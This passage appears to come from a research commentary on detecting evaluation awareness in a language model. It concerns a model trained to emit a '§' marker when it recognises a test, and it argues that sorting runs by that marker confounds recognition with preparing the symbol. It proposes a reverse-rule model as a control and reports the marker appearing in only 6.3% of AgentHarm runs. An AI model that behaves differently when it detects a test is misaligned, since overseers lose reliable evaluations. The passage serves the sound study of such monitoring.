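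The weak results could mean that the methods miss the model's recognition of a test, or that the marker is an imperfect label for it. The marker is itself an output, as Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge by calling it an explicit proxy, so sorting runs by the marker is still sorting by output. Their precautions keep the methods from simply learning to detect the model's preparation to write §. A new probe trained on the marked and unmarked runs would not have that protection. Reading the activations earlier wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the model may prepare the symbol long before emitting it. For readings taken later in the reply, Donnelly and colleagues could use only runs in which the marker had not yet appeared, which also filters the runs by output.

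A second model with the opposite rule could help separate recognition of a test from preparation to emit §. This model would emit § in ordinary conversations and leave it out during tests. A feature that represents recognition should still be more active on tests, while a feature that prepares § should be more active in ordinary conversations. The comparison would still depend on both models following their rules, which Donnelly and colleagues' model did not always do. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that involve using tools, it emitted § only 6.3% of the time even when it was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. A researcher who sorted those runs by whether § appeared would put nearly all of them in the "unaware" group.
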